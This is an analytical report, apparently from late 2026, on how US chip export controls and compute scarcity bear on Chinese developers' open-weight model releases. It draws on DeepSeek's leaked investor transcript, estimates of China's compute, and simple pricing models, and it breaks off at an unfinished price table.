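# Chip Export Controls, Compute Scarcity and Chinese Open-Weight AI Releases

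## What the chip controls restrict and what an open-weight release gives away

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Over the same period Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have begun publishing many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private. Several analysts argue that Chinese firms give models away partly because they are short of chips. This claim, often stated loosely, covers at least three mechanisms that involve different actors and require different evidence, and "because" can mean more than one thing in each.

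### Weights, licences and the cost of answering users

A large language model depends on its weights, an enormous collection of numbers learned during training. The developer repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other software send it requests. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

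Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made it, though standards bodies still argue about how much is enough. Chinese releases are generally only open-weight, with developers publishing the weights but not the training data.

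The licence released with a model's weights determines how much the developer gives up. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which is very permissive and lets anyone use, alter and resell the work. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2 model was nearly as permissive, but it required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Under a permissive licence, the developer loses the exclusive right to sell the use of its model. A third-party host (a company that runs someone else's weights on its own chips) can offer the same model at a lower price and owe the developer nothing. The developer also can't recall the files once they are released. It keeps its data, its training methods and its own paid service. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access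 after other companies begin hosting its model.

Companies can sell hosting because a finished model is still expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in mid-July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs about twenty H200s to hold one copy, or ten if it compresses each weight to half a byte. Serving more users requires more copies, because the chips must do new arithmetic for every token, the short word or piece of a word by which developers measure and price model use. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights (the active parameters) for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required.

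As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, and running the finished model, called serving or inference, takes roughly two for each token it reads or writes. Serving has therefore used as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 60 trillion for a model trained on 20 trillion. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and later rounds of training, so the real threshold is higher, but popular models can reach it. A single study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, covered 100 trillion tokens.

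That study appears in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion document from the Takshashila Institution in India, which also borrows a distinction between stock and flow from the writer Amit Kumar. Training uses a fixed stock of chips for some weeks or months to produce a file. Serving is a flow, because the need for chips rises with every additional user for as long as the service runs. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a mass-market service routinely needs ten to a hundred times as many chips for serving as for training. A firm can thus have enough chips to build an excellent model but far too few to sell it widely. Moonshot seems to have been in that position in July. Three days after it unveiled K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and a week later it published the weights.

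### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave the purpose as limiting China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. The rules covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for manufacturing them. According to a later BIS summary, they also covered some activities of "US persons". Without the limits on manufacturing, Chinese factories could eventually have replaced the missing imports. Those limits make domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend family scarce too.

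The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia was soon selling the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, in China. BIS responded with a revision on 17 October 2023 (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023), most of which took effect a month later. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the revision added a test of performance density, meaning computing performance relative to the area of the chip, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by using several small chips instead of a large one. A second law firm's account, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, lists measures against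 circumvention, including a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence just as its parent in Beijing does, which BIS (2026) repeated in guidance dated 31 May 2026.

Nvidia then built the H20, a weaker chip that fitted the new limits. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and relented that summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, if their memory bandwidth is also under a ceiling.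 TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. The H100 and H200 both rate about 15,800. Among other conditions, a maker's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

Even with Washington's permission, Chinese firms could not freely buy the H200, because Beijing has also limited imports to reduce their dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had stopped shipping again by 17 November, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

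All of these measures concerned chips that cross a border and did not cover renting computing power in a data centre abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore still run its work on the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

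Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a few other places. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites, equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI data centre. Operators who already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes American-owned buyers.

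The chip controls do not cover published weights. The United States came closest to regulating model weights in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on those of published models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed most of it, including the legal category for model weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal instrument against the spread of published weights. Chinese officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but as of August 2026 they had not put any into legislation. A Chinese developer therefore faces licensing rules on nearly every route to the best chips,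 but almost no legal obstacle to publishing the models it trains on the chips it has.

### Three versions of the claim

In the most common version of the argument, some users would pay the current price for answers that the developer lacks the chips to produce. Publishing the weights lets hosts with their own hardware meet that demand. The developer gets no direct income from this, but it could not have served those users anyway, and its model spreads. Chan argues in Scientific American that a release opens up computing capacity that other companies have already paid for and turns it into a distribution system for the model. He says that Chinese developers complain of limited compute "all the time" and that the shortage makes open weights more attractive, but the article adds that the controls do not fully explain why Chinese firms embraced open weights. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the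 stronger claim that firms publish primarily because they cannot serve demand themselves, and call limits on serving a secondary factor at most.

A second argument concerns research. Experiments also use chips, so a developer with few of them can try fewer ideas. Cheung and Wang argue that China, unable to match American spending on hardware, compensates in software by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. For Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, the help comes mainly from rivals' models. In remarks that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, he compares Chinese companies to a "study group" in which everyone builds on everyone else's public releases. But a firm can learn from its rivals' releases without publishing anything itself, so the research argument needs a further reason for a given firm to publish. Perhaps the firm expects others to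 stop sharing if it stops, or it can use outsiders' improvements in its next model.

The remaining version of the argument is about the market for Chinese chips. Most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a rival chip is of little use until somebody has made popular models run well on it. Cheung and Wang write that when a developer publishes weights, domestic chipmakers can optimise for the model directly, and software develops around Chinese hardware that Washington's controls cannot reach. Huawei and other chipmakers benefit first, along with a government that wants independence from Nvidia. The model developer benefits only later, if better domestic chips come on the market, or sooner if officials reward it for helping. It could also give its weights to Huawei privately instead of publishing them, so the argument is most persuasive where many chipmakers, hosts and customers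 all need the same model at once.

Cheung and Wang mainly explain why Beijing supports open weights. They acknowledge that this is a different question from why companies publish them, and give the companies' reasons separately. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, told an interviewer that the firm had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open release could make a developer. Li added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so openness was the only way into that market. Neither reason involves chips, and some analysts deny that even national policy is linked to the controls. A staff paper by Ngor Luong for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Kotasthane and colleagues cite, calls China's open strategy a coherent doctrine, not a "second-best adaptation" to the export controls.

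### Three senses of "driver"

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some of it arises because writers use the word "driver" in at least three senses. Calling scarcity a driver of open releases can mean that it is one of the reasons for them, that it is the main reason, or that developers with plenty of chips would keep their weights to themselves.

It is tempting to treat these as a scale from weak to strong, but the last two can come apart in either direction. Suppose a developer publishes whenever its gains from publishing exceed the exclusive revenue it gives up. Let scarcity contribute 2 units of gain and everything else (fame, trust, recruitment) contribute 5, against a loss of 6. The developer publishes, since 7 is more than 6. Scarcity is plainly the smaller consideration, and yet without it the developer would stay closed, since 5 is less than 6. Now let scarcity contribute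 5 and everything else 4, against a loss of 3. Scarcity is the main cause this time, and taking it away changes nothing, because 4 still exceeds 3. (In the serving version scarcity really works on the other side of the sum, by shrinking the revenue a developer gives up, but the logic is the same.)

Kotasthane and colleagues believe that China's open-weight strategy is overdetermined, meaning that it has more independent reasons behind it than it needs. If they are right, a founder could sincerely cite the chip shortage as a reason for publishing one model and still publish the next even if the company had plenty of chips. They are describing the country as a whole, though. A single consideration may be much more likely to change the decision of a small developer that depends on API fees than that of Alibaba, whose cloud business earns money when people use its free models.

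Each sense of the claim needs different evidence. A founder's statement that the firm lacks chips, or a release days after a service has run out of capacity, supports the claim that scarcity is a cause but gives little indication of how important it is. Comparisons between firms are better evidence of whether it is the main cause. Kotasthane and colleagues make such a comparison in the objection they emphasise most, that Alibaba has the largest stock of AI chips in China and also releases the most open-weight models. It is hardest to establish whether removing the scarcity would change developers' behaviour, because that requires cases in which a developer's access to chips changed while its other circumstances stayed much the same.

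The effect of easing the chip shortage also depends on how it is eased. Giving one developer a few thousand more H200s would reduce that developer's shortage but not end it. Lifting all the American controls would leave Beijing's import limits in place, so even a developer that releases open weights only because it lacks chips might continue to do so.

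## How much computing power Chinese developers have

### A leaked transcript from DeepSeek

The most detailed account of one Chinese developer's chips is a transcript of a private meeting in May 2026, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours with investors in the company's first outside funding round. The transcript spread online in July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The version on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), opens with a warning from the editors that speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system then tidied it. They had not checked it against the recording, so names and numbers may be wrong. Bloomberg had not verified the text either when it reported on it in Fortune (2026).

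The account of Liang's talk is still probably genuine. 李 and 温 (2026), two reporters at National Business Daily, checked their copy with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). The institution vouched for the date and the content, which is decent evidence. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising in July, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, though a forgery might have frustrated him too. The details of the account are less reliable. For example, Huxiu's own summary of the talk gives the figure for DeepSeek's chips as the total for all of China.

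Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports from the minutes that DeepSeek has computing resources equal to only about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. The H-series includes the deliberately weakened H20, but Liang, DeepSeek's founder, seems to have meant chips of the H100's class. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in late April, so unless it was also renting chips, it must have done much of the work on V4 with considerably fewer than 20,000.

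Huawei had also allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips. Liang estimated that these were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which would make them equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the bigger internet companies got more. Liang put their allotment at more than 100,000.

In the most quoted passage, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about one twentieth of their computing power. The fraction is probably a rough comparison of the computation behind comparable models, in which case Liang was boasting about efficiency as much as complaining of scarcity. It can't be a comparison of everything each side owns. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that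 Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. DeepSeek's 20,000 would be one fiftieth of even the lowest of those figures.

Liang said the shortage limits the size of the models Chinese developers can train. Liang estimated that the largest American models have around 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for Chinese ones, and that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what its chips could train, though Liang said larger ones would still be better. Two months later, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, above Liang's range for Chinese models but still far below 800 billion.

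### Estimates for the whole country

DeepSeek is not the best-supplied Chinese company. Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies own or rent. To add up different chips, Zakaria converted them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
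|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. A colleague, Corvino, also arrived at about 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing power China's AI workloads require. The two colleagues did not share their numbers until both had finished. Corvino admits that the demand-side method involves more guesswork, and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

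Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companes a smaller share, just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, because it counts only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers own and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. The same items in Zakaria's tally come to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the world total, though the two figures are not fully independent because Zakaria took many of those numbers from Epoch AI. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that about 10% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Zakaria's figure for chips physically in China, 1.8 million, is about 9% of the world total. The estimates therefore mostly agree about documented chips. The main uncertainty is about smuggled and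 rented chips, which make up half of Zakaria's total.

No single Chinese developer has anything close to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's 20,000 would be less than 1% of that total. American computing power is also dispersed, and Epoch AI notes that much of it is outside the top laboratories, but the largest American developers have far more than their Chinese counterparts. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Liang complained to the investors that China splits its resources among too many companies building foundation models, while the United States concentrates them in about three.

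### Where the chips come from

Chinese companies bought the chips in the legal category under successive versions of the American rules. Before October 2022 they could buy Nvidia's A100, and Zakaria estimates that they bought nearly 200,000. In the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links between chips. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. These stockpiles still matter because chips keep working long after their sale is banned. Liang told investors to assume that an Nvidia chip lasts five years and a Huawei chip no more than three. Zakaria's count excludes the H200s that arrived under licence between August and November 2026.

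Totals in H100-equivalents understate how many users China's imported chips can serve, perhaps by a lot, because the unit is based on arithmetic speed. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has very fast memory and may be better than an H100 for serving users.

Smuggling adds chips that the controls were meant to keep out, including H100s, H200s and the newer B200s. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This central estimate is higher than Zakaria's. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the investor meeting, Liang apparently said that DeepSeek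 could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that the big internet companies therefore needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did. Companies that buy smuggled chips give up Nvidia's technical support, which makes large clusters harder to keep running.

Rented capacity abroad, which the rule of November 2026 has begun to restrict, is the largest category and the least certain. Zakaria's estimate depends heavily on data centres in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems wrong, because in training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and their distance from the engineers matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending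 users' data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

Chinese factories supply the rest. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of Zakaria's 904,000 H100-equivalents. Companies such as Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu account for most of the remainder. Chips from different makers use different software and connections, so a developer can't easily combine them into one training cluster, but it can use each kind for separate work.

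Huawei could sell many more chips than it can make. Its manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the best chipmaking equipment because of American controls, which limits both how many chips it can produce and its yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI described Chinese AI chips as prone to defects and scattered among many developers. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside each processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. China probably makes more processors than it can equip with this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028, because Nvidia is growing much faster.

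Liang's remarks are consistent with this. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang expected the software problems with Huawei's chips to be largely solved within a year and named production capacity as the main constraint. Liang thought that constraint would probably last through 2028, but less than another five years.

### Why Huawei's chips are better at serving than at training

Liang's ratio of four Ascend 950s to one Blackwell chip is only an average. The analyst Ryan Cunningham tested it for the newsletter Tech Buzz China in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) and found that it varies with what is being compared. It takes about two Ascends to match one Nvidia GB300 in memory capacity and speed, three to five in raw arithmetic or in serving users, and eight to ten in training a frontier model.

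The gap is narrower in serving than in training because memory speed often limits how fast a model produces text, and the Ascend is only about a factor of two behind in memory speed. For each new token, the chips must read the active weights and the conversation so far from memory, and they do relatively little arithmetic with each number they read. In training, the chips process many tokens at once, so they use each weight many times after reading it, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The whole cluster must also keep exchanging updates to the weights. One slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others, and every restart takes time, so these delays get worse when a cluster uses a larger number of weaker chips.

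These ratios come from an engineering model, not side-by-side tests of the two chips, and some of the inputs are Huawei's own claims. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version designed for the heaviest work, would take about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, to complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens. The main run may account for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, since researchers also test designs and data beforehand.

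Training on Chinese chips is possible. Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the run would have taken 33 days. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only about 48 billion per token, and it performs much worse than the leading models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

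DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips might be enough to serve most or all of its paying customers, leaving its Nvidia chips for research. Cunningham calculates that the Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if they all ran the large V4-Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. Cunningham also estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid traffic is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. If the Ascends can handle that traffic, DeepSeek's shortage from late 2026 onwards is mainly of chips for experiments and training, which weakens the argument that it publishes weights because it can't serve its users.

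### Signs of rationing

Developers' behaviour gives some evidence that serving capacity ran short earlier in the year. The clearest case is Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscriptions in July and gave the reason itself. The evidence for other firms is weaker. A reader commenting on the website of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, said that developers often ran into DeepSeek's rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send in a given time) and that Zhipu had restricted sign-ups to manage its load. The reader cited no sources, and companies with plenty of chips also set rate limits.

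DeepSeek's prices are more informative, because the company has publicly linked them to the number of chips it can get. When it released V4 in April, it acknowledged that supply would remain tight until Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips, and said it expected the price of V4-Pro to fall significantly in the second half of the year as production rose. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all approaching Huawei for the same chips.

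According to the transcript, however, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had first priced one of its models high because it feared too much demand, and had later cut the price to a quarter of that. (The software garbled the model's name, but V4-Pro fits.) By May, the company apparently no longer thought it had to hold customers off. In the version that 李 and 温 published, Liang also says that demand, not computing power, ultimately limits DeepSeek's revenue from business customers. A founder who is raising money has reasons to sound relaxed about capacity, but the remark still poses a problem for explanations of DeepSeek's releases based on unserved demand, meaning paying requests that it lacks the chips to answer.

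In late July, V4-Pro still cost about $0.87 per million tokens of output, according to a comparison in Fortune (2026). Zhipu charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2, Moonshot $15 for Kimi K3 and Anthropic $50 for its Fable model. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, although it had forecast that they would fall in that half of the year. The Ascend 950s may have been arriving more slowly than it had hoped while demand kept growing, or DeepSeek may simply have wanted more revenue. Liang had told the investors that doubling the price would make little difference to how much people used the models. If he was right, a higher price would raise DeepSeek's income but do less to relieve its overloaded servers. Unlike a halt to new subscriptions, a price rise alone can't show that a developer has run out of capacity.

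### How much of the shortage comes from the US controls

The American controls caused much but not all of the shortage. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of the AI chips in China. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time. It also finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of computing power after official exports of the H20 stopped, though controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from filling the gap.

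Liang also named money as a cause. 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* reproduces remarks in which he says that companies can't buy the chips in China and that they invest much less capital than their American rivals. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026 alone, while DeepSeek's entire funding round raised a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and Moonshot's latest raised $3.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without export controls, DeepSeek could not have bought as many chips as OpenAI.

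For now, though, DeepSeek has more money than it can turn into chips. Liang wanted to spend the new funds on Nvidia hardware as fast as possible, even at a premium, and said the purchasing department would have done superbly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. That would leave well over half of the money unspent. Money would become the tighter limit only if DeepSeek tried to match the largest American models, which Liang said it could not do even with the whole sum. The two shortages also reinforce each other, because a developer with few chips earns less from its service and then has less to spend when chips become available.

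The Chinese government caused part of the chip shortage itself. Besides limiting the H200, it blocked imports of the H20, as Capacity reported in April. Because the H20 is particularly good at running models for users, the ban probably reduced developers' capacity to serve them more than the chip's small contribution in H100-equivalents suggests. One could still call these restrictions an indirect effect of the American controls, because Washington has used China's dependence on American chips as leverage.

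AI chips are scarce everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If all the controls disappeared, Chinese developers would have to bid against those companies for the same processors and memory. ByteDance might compete well. A start-up the size of Moonshot would get more and better chips than it does now, but would probably still have to turn some customers away after a popular release.

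## Releasing weights when a developer cannot serve all its users

### How other companies' chips fill the gap

In March 2026 Moonshot had customers it could not fully supply. After launching its K2.5 model, it quickly tightened its limits on each customer's tokens per minute, and some business clients offered to commit or prepay tens of millions of dollars for priority. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) gives these details, citing a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

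When a developer without enough chips to serve all its users publishes its weights, some of the waiting users go to third-party hosts, and some large firms run the model on their own hardware. Some existing users leave too, but waiting users take their places, so the developer's own chips stay busy. The developer usually collects no fee when the model runs on other companies' hardware.

A developer that releases its weights gains users and name recognition. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of June 2026 all came from Chinese companies. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who like to try different models, so the ranking probably overstates the popularity of cheap open ones. Moonshot's history is better evidence. According to the technology blog Interconnected, its first Kimi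 model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones. The blog adds that hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using those models.

But releasing a model's weights doesn't always relieve the demand on its developer. K2.5 was open-weight, so other companies could already host it when Moonshot's clients were offering to prepay. Perhaps those clients trusted Moonshot to run its own model best, or the other hosts available to them were also short of chips.

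### What a release costs at a fixed price

A small model, with invented numbers, shows why a shortage can make publishing cheap. Let D be the number of tokens that users want to buy each day at the current price, and K the number that the developer's chips can produce, both in trillions. Let s be the share of D that moves to outside hosts after a release. A closed developer sells K if K is less than D. After the release it faces a demand of (1 − s)D, and it still sells everything it can produce as long as

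(1 − s)D ≥ K, which is the same as s ≤ 1 − K/D.

If demand for a developer's model is D = 10 and its capacity is K = 4, it can lose 60% of that demand without losing any sales. With K = 8, it can lose only 20%. If 70% of demand leaves, 3 remains, so the developer with a capacity of 4 loses a quarter of its sales and the one with a capacity of 8 loses five eighths. A developer with spare capacity loses sales as soon as the first customer leaves.

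The developer has to guess s, since it depends on how well and how cheaply others will run the model. D may also grow, because a release makes the model better known and brings in people who would never have used a Chinese company's API. A queue in launch week may be gone in three months, and new chips may raise K from 4 to 8, but the developer can't take the weights back. A release that costs nothing in July can therefore cost a good deal by December, though by then the developer will probably have a newer model to sell.

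### What changes when the developer can raise its price

A developer that cannot serve all its users can raise its price. Suppose that users spend the same total on the model whatever the price, so that doubling the price halves the number of tokens they buy. As before, demand at the starting price of 1 is D = 10 and the developer's capacity is K = 4. If it keeps the weights closed, it can raise the price to 2.5, at which users want exactly 4, and take in 10 instead of 4. Now suppose that it publishes the weights, and that hosts have enough chips and can make money at a price of 1. Competition pushes the price back down to 1, and the developer's revenue falls from 10 to 4.

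If the developer has a capacity of 8, it can charge only 1.25 while its model is closed. It also takes in 10, and publishing costs it 2. The greater the shortage, the more the developer gives up by publishing, which is the opposite of the result with a fixed price. Concluding that developers give their models away because they can't serve everyone overlooks this effect.

The size of the effect depends on how easily users can switch to a different model. If a 1% rise in price drives away about 4% of demand, the developer with a capacity of 4 can raise its price by only 26%, and publishing costs it about 1 instead of 6. Good open models from rivals make demand more sensitive to price. Even so, Chinese developers have had some room to charge more. The business site 虎嗅网 reports that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and that use of the API grew by 400%. The price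 rise presumably didn't cause that growth. Zhipu's models had improved and coding agents were using far more tokens, which increased demand by more than the higher price reduced it.

### Liang's ten-month rule

Chip scarcity seems to give DeepSeek a reason to keep its weights closed. Liang told investors in May that use would barely fall if the price doubled, and in the longer transcript on 虎嗅网 he adds that DeepSeek's total revenue would nearly double. A closed developer with such customers could make a lot of money by raising prices to ration its chips.

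Liang said DeepSeek was not trying to maximise profit. It sets API prices so that newly bought hardware earns back its cost in ten months. In the version of his remarks that 李 and 温 published, he claimed that an independent host can't make a profit at those prices, so publishing the weights doesn't reduce DeepSeek's revenue. He conceded that publishing them would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, because a host could undercut it even with costs twenty times the company's own. Open weights therefore cap the developer's price at roughly what it costs another host to run the model.

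The cost gap needed for Liang's claim to hold depends on how long hardware lasts and how quickly it pays for itself. If an Nvidia chip lasts 60 months, as Liang assumed, hardware that pays for itself in ten months brings in about six times its cost over its life. Liang also gave six as the multiple, and it roughly matches DeepSeek's February 2025 figures, cited by ChinaTalk, which put the profit on R1's API at 545% of cost. A host that charges the same price but spends twice as much on hardware per token needs 20 months to recover its money, while one that spends six times as much needs all 60 months and makes no profit.

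So a host makes no profit only if it is about six times less efficient than DeepSeek. Liang told the investors that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times higher than DeepSeek's. If that means three times, a host would recover its outlay in two and a half years and double it over five, before paying for electricity and staff. That return is above zero, though few investors would like it on equipment that becomes outdated so quickly. Huawei chips last three years at most, so a host using them would make no profit if its costs were 3.6 times DeepSeek's.

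If Liang's claim is right, DeepSeek's revenue is safer but the unserved-demand argument is weaker. Few hosts will take on a model's traffic if they can't make money from it, so publishing the weights shifts little of the load. Liang still seems to have wanted competitors to try hosting DeepSeek's models. In quotations collected in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says he hopes they will manage to deploy the models and worries only that they will get details wrong or run them at too high a cost.

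Some organizations will run a model without earning anything from it directly. A cloud company may offer it to attract customers for its other services, and a bank or ministry may run it to keep data on its own servers. After R1 came out, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected it to their internal systems. Independent hosts, however, seem to have taken only a small part of the paid market in China. SiliconFlow, the largest of them, earned about $7.7 million in 2025 from all the models it ran, according to 虎嗅网, while Zhipu earned 190 million yuan, or roughly $27 million, from its cloud API. The big cloud platforms probably handled much more usage than SiliconFlow.

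### DeepSeek's price rise in August

DeepSeek has since given up the prices on which Liang based his claim. It launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million tokens of output, then cut the price by 75% in May. This fits the price cut that Liang described to the investors. In late June, as Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, reported, the company planned to charge $1.77 at busy hours, about twice the ordinary price. The increase that it announced on 13 August was much larger. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, gives the old and new prices for V4-Pro in yuan per million tokens:

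| | Old price | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
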